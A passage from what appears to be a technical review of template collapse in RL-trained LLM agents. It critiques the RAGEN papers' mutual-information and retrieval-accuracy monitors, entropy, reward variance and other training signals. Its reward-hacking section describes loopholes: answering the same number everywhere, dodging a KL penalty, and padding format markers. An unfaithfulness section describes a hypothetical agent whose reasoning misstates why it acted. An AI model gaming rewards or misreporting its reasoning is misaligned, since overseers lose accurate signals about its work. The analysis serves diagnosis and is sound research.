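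*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal KL-regularized policy gives every action a nonzero probability, provided the reference model does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof doesn't rule out the collapse described above, because an action that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another still has a nonzero probability, but no one will ever see it in a sample. *SAGE* (2026) points out that, in practice, this kind of training neglects rare outputs even when they earn reward.

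The reward can also give repeated answers the same score as varied ones. In Zhang and colleagues' task, a model predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, and several may be correct. With one point per correct answer, four rollouts earn 4 points in total whether they all name the same correct diagnosis or four different ones. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the credit for each diagnosis by the number of rollouts that name it, so four rollouts that repeat one correct diagnosis earn 1 point in total, while four that name different correct ones still earn 4.

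Coverage is the range of solutions a model can reach for one prompt, whereas template collapse is a loss of differences in reasoning between prompts. An agent that finds only one route through each grid but describes that route accurately has lost coverage, though its reasoning still depends on the input. An agent that writes the same generic plan for every grid but still tries many different routes has kept coverage, even though its reasoning no longer depends on the input. Researchers detect lost coverage by comparing the trained model's pass@k with the base model's at a large k, and they detect template collapse by comparing reasoning across inputs.

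The formula from GX-Chen and colleagues also implies that if a generic trace and a specific trace earn the same reward on a given prompt, the optimal policy keeps them in the base model's proportions. A KL penalty toward an input-dependent base model therefore does not favor generic reasoning at the optimum. If the penalty contributes to template collapse, it must do so during training, which usually stops well short of that optimum.

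### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model earns its reward without doing what the designers intended. For example, some methods train on math problems without known answers and reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. A model that answers 7 to every problem always agrees with itself, so it earns full reward while solving almost none of them.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) addresses this shortcut, which it calls global mode collapse. Its method excludes the answer tokens from both the reward-driven update and the KL penalty, so that learning has to go through the reasoning. The paper claims to prove that this prevents the collapse. Part of the argument is that the KL penalty on collapsed reasoning grows with the length of the trace, which assumes that the collapsed text departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of its positions. But a model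 could write ordinary reasoning and then steer to the same answer in its last sentence. It would then depart from the reference model at only a few positions and avoid most of the penalty.

The reward in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* has a similar loophole. It is the negative of the average token entropy, so any text that the model writes with complete certainty earns the maximum reward of zero, whether or not the text is correct.

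An agent with template collapse may really solve its task. A Sokoban puzzle is solved once the box reaches the target, however generic the agent's plan was. The *RAGEN* rollout in which the model pushed the box into place with faulty reasoning was not reward hacking in this sense either, because the reward correctly recorded where the box ended up.

Whether template collapse counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers meant the reward to measure. The format penalty in *RAGEN* is partly meant to encourage structured reasoning, but an agent can avoid it by putting any text between the markers. If the designers meant the format check to secure real reasoning, an agent that fills the space with a stock phrase is exploiting it.

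An independent check of task performance can usually distinguish reward hacking from template collapse. For the math model, researchers can compare its answers with known solutions. If the reward is high but the true accuracy is low, the model is hacking the reward, whether or not its reasoning is generic. If both are high and the reasoning doesn't depend on the problem, the model has template collapse alone.

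### Unfaithful reasoning

A reasoning trace is unfaithful if it does not reflect what drove the model's answer. Suppose a shopping agent always clicks the first search result. When a customer asks for a red shirt under $30, the agent writes that it compared the colors and prices of shirts and chose the best match, and when another asks for a blue lamp under $50, it writes the same about lamps. These traces depend on the input, since a reader could match each one to its request, but they are unfaithful because the agent chose only by the order of the results.

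Suppose a second agent behaves the same way but writes, in varying words, that it will click the first result, whether the request is for a shirt, a lamp or anything else. Its reasoning is faithful but does not depend on the request, so it meets the definition of template collapse. The two agents buy the same products and earn the same rewards. A measure of mutual information would flag only the second agent, even though its reasoning is more faithful than the first agent's.

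Researchers can tell these failures apart by experiment. To test for unfaithful reasoning, they can keep the request fixed and change the order of the search results. If the first agent clicks whatever is now on top and still writes that it compared prices, its explanation is unfaithful. To test for template collapse, they can change the request and see whether the reasoning changes with it. They can also edit the reasoning and see whether the action changes to match, a method that a later section covers.

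Published agent runs provide only indirect evidence of unfaithfulness. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their half-billion-parameter agent without written reasoning and compared it with the usual version. On Sokoban, the agent with reasoning succeeded 21.48% of the time and the one without it 20.73%. When the researchers replaced the grid's symbols with unfamiliar ones, the agent without reasoning did better, at 26.17% against 18.75%. The agent therefore did not need written reasoning to reach these scores. But the two versions were trained separately, so the comparison does not show that the agent with reasoning ignored what it wrote.

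A single rollout is also hard to interpret. On the second turn of the Sokoban attempt with faulty reasoning, the player stood directly below the box. The model wrote that it needed to move left and push the box on the left, then moved left, left, up. It was wrong about where the box was, but the moves followed the direction it had stated and brought the player to the box's left side, where it could push the box onto the target on the next turn. The text may well have guided the moves, in which case the reasoning was incorrect but faithful.

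### The failures compared

The table gives the typical pattern for each failure. If a failure has no fixed pattern, neither conditional entropy nor mutual information can identify it.

| Failure | Reward | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template collapse | Can rise, hold steady or fall | Stays high | Falls toward zero | Change the input: the reasoning doesn't change with it, though its wording varies |
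| Echo Trap | Rises early, then stalls or drops | Usually falls, sometimes swings | Low if all inputs share the phrase | Repeat one input: the text is nearly identical each time |
| Entropy collapse | Usually rises, then levels off | Falls | Can stay high | Repeat one input to confirm low variety, then compare inputs: each may still have its own trace |
| Loss of coverage | Success on one attempt rises | Often falls, but wording can still vary | Can stay high | Compare pass@k with the base model's at a large k |
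| Reward hacking | Rises while the intended task goes undone | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Score the intended task independently |
| Unfaithful reasoning | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Change the suspected cause of the action, or edit the reasoning, and see whether the action follows |

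## Measuring whether reasoning depends on the input

Detecting template collapse during training requires a measure that falls when an agent's reasoning stops differing between inputs. In theory, the mutual information between inputs and reasoning, I(X;Z), is such a measure, but nobody can calculate it exactly for texts as long as a reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues estimate it by comparing each trace's probability given its own input with its probability given the other inputs in the batch.

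### Why the exact value is out of reach

Mutual information is defined as a sum over every possible input and every possible trace. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible traces of only ten tokens, and real traces are usually much longer. A puzzle generator can also produce far more grids than a training run will use.

Estimating mutual information by counting how often each trace appears with each input works for an agent with a few fixed phrasings, but it fails on real text. Suppose a collapsed agent writes 128 traces for eight grids, all slightly different wordings of one generic plan. No two traces are identical, so each occurs with only one grid and appears to identify it. The estimate is therefore 3 bits, the maximum for eight grids, although the true value is zero.

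A language model offers a way around this because it assigns a probability to any text. Given an input followed by a finished trace, the model computes the probability of each token in the trace from everything before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-likelihood of the trace under that input. This procedure, called teacher forcing, generates no new text and works for any input, even one that did not produce the trace. Each of the collapsed agent's 128 wordings would be about as likely under one grid as under another.

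### Scoring every trace under every input

The method starts with P inputs and G traces from each. The software computes the log-likelihood of every trace under every input:

$$L_{i,k,j}=\log p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j).$$

Here Z_{i,k} is the k-th trace from input i, and j is the input under which the model scores it. With 8 inputs and 16 traces per input, there are 128 traces and 1,024 scores.

Each trace then gets two summary scores, both divided by its length in tokens, |Z|:

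$$\text{matched}_{i,k}=\frac{L_{i,k,i}}{|Z_{i,k}|},\qquad \text{marginal}_{i,k}=\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}e^{L_{i,k,j}}.$$

The matched score uses only the trace's own input. The marginal score uses the trace's average probability across all P inputs, including its own. It averages the probabilities, not their logarithms. For example, if a trace has log-likelihoods of −10, −30 and −30 under three inputs, the average of the logarithms is about −23.3, but the logarithm of the average probability is about −11.1, because the first probability is almost 500 million times as large as each of the others.

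The estimate of mutual information is the average matched score minus the average marginal score, where a bar stands for the average over all traces:

$$\hat I(X;Z)=\overline{\text{matched}}-\overline{\text{marginal}}.$$

If a trace is equally likely under every input, its matched and marginal scores are equal and it adds nothing to the estimate. A trace adds a positive amount if it is more likely under its own input than under the average input, and subtracts from the estimate if it is less likely. Wang and colleagues also log the negatives of the average matched and marginal scores, which estimate conditional and marginal entropy.

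### The variants

Wang and colleagues derive several measures from the same grid of scores. The simplest is retrieval accuracy. In the ICLR version, they describe each trace as a query that retrieves its source from the batch.

| Measure | Calculation | Value under full collapse | Maximum with P inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | Share of traces whose own input scores highest | 1/P | 1 |
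| Recall@k | Share of traces whose own input is among the k highest | k/P | 1 |
| Per-token estimate | Average of matched minus marginal | 0 | log P divided by trace length |
| Per-sequence estimate | The same difference without dividing by length | 0 | log P |
| Normalized estimate | Per-token estimate divided by the standard deviation of the batch's marginal scores | 0 | Depends on that standard deviation |
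| Smoothed normalized estimate | The same, with a running standard deviation | 0 | Depends on the running value |

The paper's main proxies for whether reasoning depends on the input are retrieval accuracy and the smoothed normalized estimate. The normalization divides by a running standard deviation, which is nine-tenths its previous value plus one-tenth the current batch's value. If the running value is 0.10 and the current batch's is 0.20, the running value rises only to 0.11. The software adds 0.001 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

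Normalization keeps the curve steadier, but the normalized estimate is no longer an amount of information. Suppose the per-token estimate stays at 0.01 while the standard deviation of the marginal scores falls from 0.099 to 0.019. The normalized estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the reasoning depends on the input no more than before. Anyone tracking the normalized estimate during training should also plot the standard deviation.

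Each measure also has a first-turn version and an all-turns version. The formulas assume one input per prompt, which fits the first turn because all 16 rollouts start from the same situation. By the second turn, the rollouts usually have different inputs because they have taken different actions and seen different observations. The paper does not specify which of these inputs represents the prompt when the software scores traces from other prompts.

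The paper also leaves unclear how many inputs it uses to measure retrieval accuracy. Under full collapse, accuracy would be at chance, which is 12.5% for the 8 prompts in the main training runs, but the paper's example of chance is 1.56%, for 64 prompts. The paper also reports that recall@8 falls during training without filtering. With only eight inputs, recall@8 would always be 100%, so this measurement must use a larger set.

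The column heading "MI proxy" refers to different quantities in different tables. In the experiments on ways of selecting training data, it means retrieval accuracy. The comparison of prompt filtering with rollout filtering includes a value of 1.80, which is too high for an accuracy. It is also too high for a per-token estimate, which with eight inputs cannot exceed 2.08 divided by the length of the trace. The estimates of 0.83 for unfiltered training and 0.20 for training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rollouts are from the same column, so they aren't accuracies either. They are about 40% and 10% of the maximum if they are per-sequence estimates over eight inputs, but if they are normalized, they can't be read as percentages of that maximum.

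### A three-input example

Suppose an agent receives three inputs and each of its traces is ten tokens long. The table shows three cases, with estimates per sequence in nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. For three inputs, the maximum is log 3, about 1.10 nats.

| Log-likelihood under own input | Log-likelihood under each other input | Estimate | Retrieval accuracy |
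|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −30 | 1.10 nats | 100% |
| −10 | −10 | 0 nats | 33%, by chance |
| −10 | −10.1 | 0.066 nats | 100% |

In the first case, the trace has almost no probability under the other two inputs, so its average probability is about one-third of its probability under its own input. The logarithm of the ratio of own-input to average probability is therefore about log 3. The matched score is −1 per token and the marginal score is about −1.11, so the estimate, which is the difference between them, is about 0.11 per token.

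In the second case all the scores are equal, so the trace contains no information about its input. Software that breaks ties by picking the first input will be right for one input in three.

In the third case, the average probability is about 94% of the probability under the trace's own input. The estimate is the negative logarithm of this ratio, about 0.066, which is only 6% of its maximum. Yet every trace still scores highest under its own input. Retrieval accuracy counts a lead of 0.1 nats the same as a lead of 20, so it can be perfect when the estimated input dependence of a batch is close to zero.

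How likely is that in practice? The per-sequence estimate can also be written as

$$\hat I_{\text{seq}}=\log P+\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\log w_{i,k},\qquad w_{i,k}=\frac{e^{L_{i,k,i}}}{\sum_j e^{L_{i,k,j}}}.$$

By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the trace came from its own input if all P inputs were equally likely beforehand. In the third case, w is about 0.36. If the model sampled its traces from the same probabilities the software uses for scoring, only about 36% of traces with this pattern of scores would come from the highest-scoring input. Three correct matches in a row would happen about 5% of the time, and 128 in a row almost never. Over many such traces, retrieval accuracy would settle near 36%, and the estimate would settle near 0.001 nats because mismatched traces contribute negative values.

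Perfect retrieval on a large batch, combined with an estimate near zero, would therefore suggest that the text was scored with different probabilities from those used to sample it. Sampling temperature could cause this. A low temperature makes a model choose its most probable words more often, and at the lowest setting it always chooses the most probable one. A preference of 0.1 nats could then be enough for each input to produce its own wording every time. The text would identify its input perfectly, even though scores computed without the temperature adjustment would barely differ between inputs. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 0.5 on their test prompts, so anyone measuring input dependence on those outputs should score them at the same temperature.

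### Related methods

In the rewritten formula, estimating mutual information amounts to a multiple-choice test of picking which of P candidate inputs produced a trace. Machine-learning researchers call this approach contrastive estimation. It often requires training a separate model to judge which pairs belong together, but a language model already provides the probability of any trace under any input.

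Wang and colleagues cite several papers on reconstructing a prompt from a model's output, including *Language Model Inversion* (2023) and *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024). Reconstruction is harder than retrieval because it requires much more information. If only one of eight grids needs a push to the left, a trace containing "push left" is enough to identify that grid, but not to redraw it. High retrieval accuracy shows that traces differ between the inputs in a batch, not that they describe those inputs in any detail.

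### The ceiling and the choice of inputs

The per-sequence estimate cannot exceed log P, where P is the number of inputs. This limit is 2.08 nats for 8 inputs and 4.16 for 64. When tested on eight grids, an agent whose reasoning distinguishes thousands of grids therefore scores the same as one whose reasoning distinguishes only those eight.

With long traces, the estimate easily reaches this ceiling because small differences in probability add up over many tokens. Suppose each trace is 20 nats more likely under its own grid than under any of the seven others, and training reduces that lead to 5 nats. The estimate falls only from 2.08 to 2.03, and retrieval accuracy would hardly change either. The average lead itself has no ceiling, so plotting it would show the decline earlier.

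The estimate also depends on which inputs are in the batch. Duplicate inputs lower it. If a batch of eight contains two copies each of four grids, even an agent that reasons perfectly about every grid can reach only log 4, or 1.39 nats, and a retrieval accuracy of about 50%. Mixing environments can raise the estimate even when the agent's reasoning is generic within each environment. Suppose a batch contains four Sokoban grids and four math problems, and the agent has one generic plan for grids and another for math. Its retrieval accuracy would be 25%, twice the chance level, and its estimate would be log 2, or 0.69 nats, although its reasoning does not distinguish one grid from another. Drawing each batch from a single environment prevents this inflation, but the batch can still contain duplicates.

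A new set of prompts at each iteration therefore adds noise to the curve. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues define their measures on a fixed collection of prompts, which would remove this source of variation. Even then, retrieval accuracy is imprecise near chance. If 128 matches were independent guesses among eight inputs, luck would typically move accuracy about three percentage points from the expected 12.5%. Traces from the same input tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

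Trace length can change the per-token estimate even when the reasoning remains equally informative. With eight inputs, the maximum is about 0.010 nats per token for a 200-token trace and 0.021 for a 100-token trace, so an agent that identifies its input perfectly in both cases would double its score by writing half as much. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning became shorter during training in all eight environments they examined. Because shorter traces tend to raise the per-token estimate, a fall in the estimate while traces shrink is stronger evidence of lost input dependence than the same fall at constant length.

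### Scoring with the trained model

The paper is inconsistent about which model does the scoring. It is the model being trained in the main text, but a fixed language model in the appendix. According to the appendix, the scores are exact entropies or mutual information only if the scoring model's probabilities match those of the model that wrote the traces.

The current policy meets that condition if the software scores the traces before the next update, using the same sampling settings that produced them. The per-sequence estimate then equals, on average, the true mutual information for the inputs in the batch, treated as equally likely. If the batch is a random sample from a larger population of inputs, the estimate tends to fall below the population's value, because a few inputs produce less varied traces than the whole population does.

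A fixed scorer stays the same throughout training, so changes in its scores can come only from the traces and their inputs. But it may miss distinctions that the trained model makes, and it may assign the wrong probabilities to wording that the model has adopted during training.

Neither kind of scorer measures whether a distinction is relevant to the task. Suppose the agent begins its plan with "First" for some grids and "To start" for others, for no reason connected to the puzzle. This is real statistical dependence on the input, and the trained model's probabilities will reflect it. Many such habits can add up over a long trace. If the trace's own input leads every other input by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the lead is 3 nats over 300 tokens. With eight inputs, such a trace contributes about 1.78 of the possible 2.08 nats, even if a human reader sees only boilerplate.

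Copied input also inflates the estimate, as when an agent writes out the grid before a generic plan. Deleting the copied part before scoring would help isolate the plan, but the model would then be scoring text it did not write in that form, so its probabilities for the plan might be misleading.

The paper validates the measures mainly by comparing them with task success, which doesn't resolve these problems. It also reports that several versions of the measure fall together when training runs without filtering, but this is weak confirmation because they all come from the same grid of scores and share most of its biases. A more direct check would replace a known share of an agent's traces with generic text and test whether the estimate falls by at least as much as the mixing lemma predicts.

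### The cost of the mismatched scores

Wang and colleagues write that their measures reuse the inputs and traces from training and need "no additional model or inference pass". The method needs no additional model if the trained model does the scoring, and it generates no new text. However, computing the full set of scores does require additional inference passes.

With 8 inputs and 16 traces per input, scoring every trace against every input produces 1,024 scores. Of these, 128 pair a trace with its own input, and training may already supply them because PPO and GRPO need the probabilities of the sampled tokens. The other 896, or 87.5%, pair a trace with an input that did not produce it. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the model has to process the trace again after each different input. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the implementation, but that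 appendix covers only filtering experiments. Elsewhere, the paper mentions "the overhead of MI estimation".

The extra scores require seven additional forward passes per trace. A training update takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which together usually need about as much computation as three forward passes. If traces were as long as whole rollouts, the scoring would therefore need more than twice the computation of a single policy update. Scoring is less demanding than this because a first-turn trace is only part of a rollout, the software can process each input once and reuse the result for every trace, and the model can score all the tokens of a finished trace in parallel, whereas it has to generate them one at a time.

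In general, the number of mismatched scores is P(P − 1)G. If the number of inputs rises from 8 to 64 while the total stays at 128 rollouts, each input has two traces. The ceiling then doubles from 2.08 to 4.16 nats, but the number of mismatched scores rises from 896 to 8,064. Scoring a single trace from each of eight inputs would require only 56 mismatched scores but give a noisier estimate. A trainer could also run the full eight-input calculation every ten iterations, which would cut the mismatched scores in a 400-iteration run from 358,400 to 35,840.

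## Which warning signs separate improvement from collapse

A useful warning sign appears in a failing run before performance drops and rarely appears in a run that is going well. Trainers can measure all the candidate signs in this section during an ordinary training run, without editing the model's inputs or reasoning. The evidence for them is about which sign changed first within a run and which ones correlate with success across runs.

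### The order of events without filtering

When Wang and colleagues trained without filtering out prompts whose rollouts earned similar rewards, retrieval accuracy fell early and task success fell later. Entropy stayed high throughout according to the main text, but spiked according to the caption. Wang and colleagues conclude that falling retrieval accuracy can serve as an early warning.

The paper's description of these curves gives no step numbers, so the length of the warning is unclear. It also doesn't name the environment, although the paper's detailed filtering experiments all train Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban. Retrieval accuracy declined before success "degrades", but success could have been still climbing or already level in between. If it had leveled off, a trainer would already have had a reason to investigate, but if it was still climbing, the success curve alone would have looked healthy.

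The curves show success rate, not reward, and the two can diverge on Sokoban because each action reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent whose success rate stays at zero can still raise its reward from −1 to −0.2 by cutting its actions from ten to two.

A separate table suggests that success was still climbing while retrieval accuracy fell. Without filtering, success peaked at 17%, when retrieval accuracy was 0.54. With the default filter, retrieval accuracy was 0.84 at peak success. Both runs started from the same model, and filtering reportedly reduced the decline in retrieval accuracy, so the starting value was probably 0.84 or higher. If so, the unfiltered run had lost more than a third of its retrieval accuracy by the time success peaked. This inference is weaker than measurements from the start and peak of one run would be, because it compares two runs and assumes that the table and the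 curves describe similar training.

Steady retrieval accuracy does not show that a model is learning, because a model that training never changed would keep exactly the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays close enough to the reference model on every input, as measured by KL divergence, its mutual information also stays close to the reference model's. In their curves, KL and entropy regularization kept the mutual-information measures stable, as filtering did, but they report that tuning the two regularizers rarely produced both high mutual information and clearly better performance. A trainer therefore also needs the success rate to tell whether a model is improving.

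### Correlation with success across runs

Wang and colleagues also compared runs with different strengths of KL penalty, entropy bonus and filtering. For each candidate signal, they calculated its Spearman correlation with task success, which is +1 if the runs rank in the same order on both, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The best mutual-information measure, a normalized estimate covering all turns, had a correlation of +0.39. The correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14.

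A correlation of +0.39 is modest. If mutual information and success were jointly normal, the run with higher mutual information would be more successful in about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Under the same assumption, the run with lower entropy would be more successful in about 55% of pairs, so neither measure is reliable enough to judge a single run.

Entropy is a weak monitor here because its correlation with success is close to zero. The paper adds that entropy "points in the wrong direction", but the negative sign is a problem only for someone who expects high entropy to accompany success. If entropy fell reliably as success rose, it would be a good monitor.

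The paper's text does not give the number of runs used to calculate these correlations. With 26 independent runs, a correlation of +0.39 would just pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but a correlation of −0.14 would need almost 200 runs to pass. The +0.39 is also the highest value among several related measures, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

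Mutual information can also correlate with success across tuned runs without giving early warning of collapse. Suppose ten unfiltered runs have low mutual information and success rates around 15%, ten filtered runs have high mutual information and success rates around 30%, and the two quantities are unrelated within each group. The correlation across all twenty runs would still be strong, but mutual information would only distinguish filtered runs from unfiltered ones. A trainer watching one run needs to know whether a fall in mutual information at step 100 makes a fall in success by step 200 more likely.

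### Runs that break the pattern

Several runs in the paper's Sokoban experiments do not fit the pattern. The table lists six of them, with retrieval accuracy and entropy from the step when success peaked.

| Prompts used for updates | Best success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy | Success ever below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance at least 20% of the batch's highest | 45% | 0.36 | 3.01 | No |
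| The half with the highest reward variance | 44% | 0.89 | 1.47 | No |
| The half with the lowest reward variance | 29% | 0.47 | 5.31 | No |
| The quarter with the highest reward variance | 22% | 0.86 | 1.28 | No |
| All prompts | 17% | 0.54 | 2.76 | Yes |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 0.91 | 1.65 | Yes |

The first two runs were almost equally successful, but the traces matched their own inputs 36% of the time in one and 89% in the other. The last run had the highest retrieval accuracy but the lowest success rate, so choosing among these runs by retrieval accuracy would have selected the worst one.

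Across the twelve distinct settings the paper lists for these experiments, the Spearman correlation with best success works out to −0.16 for retrieval accuracy and −0.05 for entropy. Without the first and last runs in the table, the correlation for retrieval accuracy becomes +0.46. With only a dozen runs, the sign of a correlation can therefore depend on which settings the researchers include.

Retrieval accuracy also poorly separates the five runs whose success fell below 1% at some point from the seven whose success did not. Across the 35 possible pairs of one run from each group, the stable run has higher retrieval accuracy in 19, close to what chance would produce, and lower entropy in 25. The sample is too small to show that entropy is the better signal, but it doesn't support the claim that retrieval accuracy is better.

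Results also vary between runs with nominally the same settings. Unfiltered training peaked at 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% in different tables, and training with the default filter peaked at 23.6%, 28.9% and 38%. The gap between 45% and 16% is probably too large to be due to chance, but runs in the middle of the ranking could easily rank differently if the experiment were repeated.

These counterexamples weaken the claim that retrieval accuracy tracks success, but they do not test whether it works as an early warning. Each value comes from a single step, so it does not show whether retrieval accuracy fell before success did. In the length-selected run, retrieval accuracy could have been 0.91 at the peak and then dropped before a later failure. The most successful run's value of 0.36 is well above chance, whether the batch held 8 inputs or 64, so that run had not fully collapsed into templates.

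The "MI proxy" column in the paper's other tables does not always contain retrieval accuracy, so their readings cannot be added to this table. The comparison of prompt filtering with rollout filtering also includes a counterexample, the run described earlier in which success was higher but the estimate was lower than without filtering.

High retrieval accuracy can also coexist with reasoning that does not change with what happens during a rollout. In a WebShop example that Wang and colleagues give in *RAGEN*, a half-billion-parameter model had to find beige pillows, 20 by 20 inches, for under $30. On the search results page, it wrote that it was searching for pillows with that color, size and price. It wrote the same sentence on the product page, and again on the ninth turn, just before it clicked "black". Software could easily match this sentence to its request among other shopping requests.

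### Reward spread and gradient norm

Reward spread, the standard deviation of reward across rollouts from the same prompt, takes almost no computation. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues compared when reward spread and mean reward changed in three PPO runs. They also listed when the gradient norm spiked in each environment, but did not specify the algorithm.

| Environment | Reward spread | Mean reward | Gradient norm spikes |
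|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its low around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

On FrozenLake, the drop in reward spread came 50 steps before the collapse. On Sokoban, reward spread and mean reward fell together, so the drop gave no warning. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point 50 steps before mean reward peaked, so stopping training there would have missed part of the improvement.

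Bandit's reward rules probably explain the low at step 70. An agent that always picks the safe option gets a fixed reward, so its reward spread is zero. One that always picks the risky option has a spread of about 0.43 even if it behaves identically in every rollout, so a high spread can come entirely from luck. The low may therefore mark a period when the model mostly chose the safe option, before it moved to the better one. Wang and colleagues describe agents making that shift on this task.

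Even without luck, a low spread is ambiguous because rollouts become alike both when they all fail and when they all succeed. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is about 0.22 at a success rate of either 5% or 95%, so low reward variance can occur when a model fails most of the time or succeeds most of the time. On FrozenLake, reward variance dropped sharply while performance was near its best. A trainer can tell the two cases apart by checking mean reward. *RAGEN-2*'s stopping rule for low reward variance does not include this check, so it could stop a run that has mastered its prompts.

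Wang and colleagues report a correlation of +0.63 between reward variance and task reward, higher than the +0.39 between mutual information and success. The reward variance correlation could be partly arithmetic. If the reward is either 1 or 0, variance rises with the success rate up to 50%, then falls. Raising the success rate from 10% to 30%, for example, raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.21. The correlation therefore probably depends on task difficulty, and it does not show that high variance causes good performance.

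Gradient norm seems more useful for confirming failures than for predicting them. On FrozenLake, it spiked at the same step that mean reward collapsed, and on Sokoban, it spiked about 100 steps after mean reward collapsed. Wang and colleagues treat such spikes as a sign that recovery has become unlikely.

Neither signal would necessarily flag an agent that writes the same generic plan for every grid but solves only some of its attempts.

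### The loss and the output format

Training software also reports the loss, which the optimizer minimizes, but a loss near zero does not mean that training has converged. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, so the advantages in each group add up to zero. On the first update after new rollouts, the policy is still the one that produced them, so the reward-driven part of the loss is zero for every group, even if its gradient is large.

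*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns against treating a near-zero loss as a sign of convergence. It adds that the loss is also uninformative when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, because the only gradient then comes from the KL penalty.

*CIGPO* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that stopped following the required output format while being trained with GRPO to answer questions from retrieved evidence. By step 200, the reported policy loss was 0.000 and every group had zero advantage, so the model no longer received a reward signal that could help it recover. In this run, the share of groups with zero advantage was more informative than the loss because it showed that learning from reward had stopped.

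A format check would have caught that failure, but it does not catch template collapse. In *RAGEN-2*, some runs kept near-perfect format validity while mutual information was low. The check accepts any plan between the required markers, whether generic or specific. High format validity is therefore not evidence that the reasoning depends on the input, though a drop is still a reason to inspect a run.

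### Reasoning length

Reasoning became much shorter during training in both studies. In *RAGEN*, the average on Sokoban fell from 307.1 tokens at the start to 104.6 at step 100 and 89.5 at step 200, about the same proportional drop as on Bandit. The Sokoban figures may count the whole response, because Wang and colleagues list the same 89.5 elsewhere as response length. An agent trained without written reasoning still averaged 60 tokens at step 200, so if both figures include the action, the agent trained with reasoning was writing only about 30 tokens of it by then.

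*RAGEN-2* calls this shortening a behavioral signature of template collapse and says it occurs in eight environments. But the eight curves cover only seven, because Sokoban appears twice, once with filtering and once without. Reasoning became shorter in both Sokoban runs, although Wang and colleagues report that filtering, their remedy for template collapse, preserves input dependence. A fall in length alone therefore cannot distinguish the filtered run from the unfiltered one. For most of the other environments, Wang and colleagues report no measure of input dependence that would connect the shorter text to template collapse.

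An agent can also write less because it no longer needs to explain so much. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained a second agent on a version of Bandit in which the names of the options suggest the wrong choice. By step 200, reasoning had fallen from 66.0 to 17.6 tokens in the ordinary version and from 68.8 to 30.7 in the misleading one. The longer reasoning on the harder version suggests that length partly reflects how much explanation the task requires. This comparison covers only one small model, and longer reasoning is not necessarily better.

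### Why entropy was first a warning and then a blind spot

In 2025, Wang and colleagues recommended entropy as an early indicator of collapse. A year later, largely the same group wrote that entropy cannot detect template collapse. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different failures and different ways of using entropy.

*RAGEN* uses changes in entropy, such as rapid rises, to anticipate a drop in reward. *RAGEN-2* examines whether high or stable entropy shows that reasoning depends on the input, and the earlier example with four grids illustrates why it does not. *RAGEN* also averages token entropy over whole responses to test prompts, whereas *RAGEN-2* estimates the entropy of the reasoning alone.

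Wang and colleagues report that entropy spiked in the unfiltered run while retrieval accuracy declined, so "invisible" is still too strong a word for the published runs. At peak success, entropy was 2.76 without filtering and 1.64 with the default filter. A trainer who followed the 2025 advice would have seen the rapid rise and had a reason to inspect the run.

The spike alone would not have identified the problem, because entropy rises when a model finds more ways to word a generic plan, when it explores more solutions that still fit each grid, and when its text degrades into near-random words. Retrieval accuracy helps narrow down the cause, since it falls when plans are generic or text is near-random but can stay high when the model is exploring solutions that fit the grid. If entropy had remained stable, as described in the paper's abstract, an entropy monitor would have given no warning.

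### Replication and larger models

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the retrieval-accuracy results or published criticism of them, although recent work could be easy to miss. The three versions of the work, and *RAGEN* before them, come largely from one group, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Evidence from larger models is also thin. *RAGEN-2* reports success rates for models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but all the mutual-information values in its tables come from Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban. Filtering raised the 14-billion-parameter model's Sokoban success by 4.6 percentage points, but that gain does not show whether the model's reasoning became generic without the filter, or whether retrieval accuracy would have warned of it.

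*RAGEN* reports that larger models tended to write longer and more coherent reasoning in its examples, especially on Bandit and WebShop. Because retrieval accuracy reaches its ceiling more easily on long traces, it might give a later warning of collapse in larger models.

Another group could test the warning by training a few dozen models with identical settings but different random seeds, and logging retrieval accuracy and success at every evaluation. They could then count how often retrieval accuracy fell before success did, by how many steps, and how often success kept rising anyway. Because every run would use the same settings, the filter could not create the correlation.

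## Tests that change the input or the reasoning

Retrieval accuracy can show that an agent's reasoning differs between inputs, but neither it nor any other signal in a training log can show that the agent uses this reasoning to choose its actions. To test that, researchers have to intervene by changing a fact in the input, editing the reasoning before the agent acts, or moving the agent to an altered version of its task.

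### Three agents and two grids

Suppose two Sokoban grids differ only in the position of the target. Each is a three-by-three room with no inner walls, with the box in the middle and the player in the bottom left corner. In grid A, the target is the square to the right of the box, so the player must step up and then push right. In grid B, the target is the square above the box, so the player must step right and then push up.

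Three agents solve both grids but arrive at their moves differently:

- The healthy agent writes a specific plan, such as stepping up and pushing right on grid A, and its moves follow from the plan.
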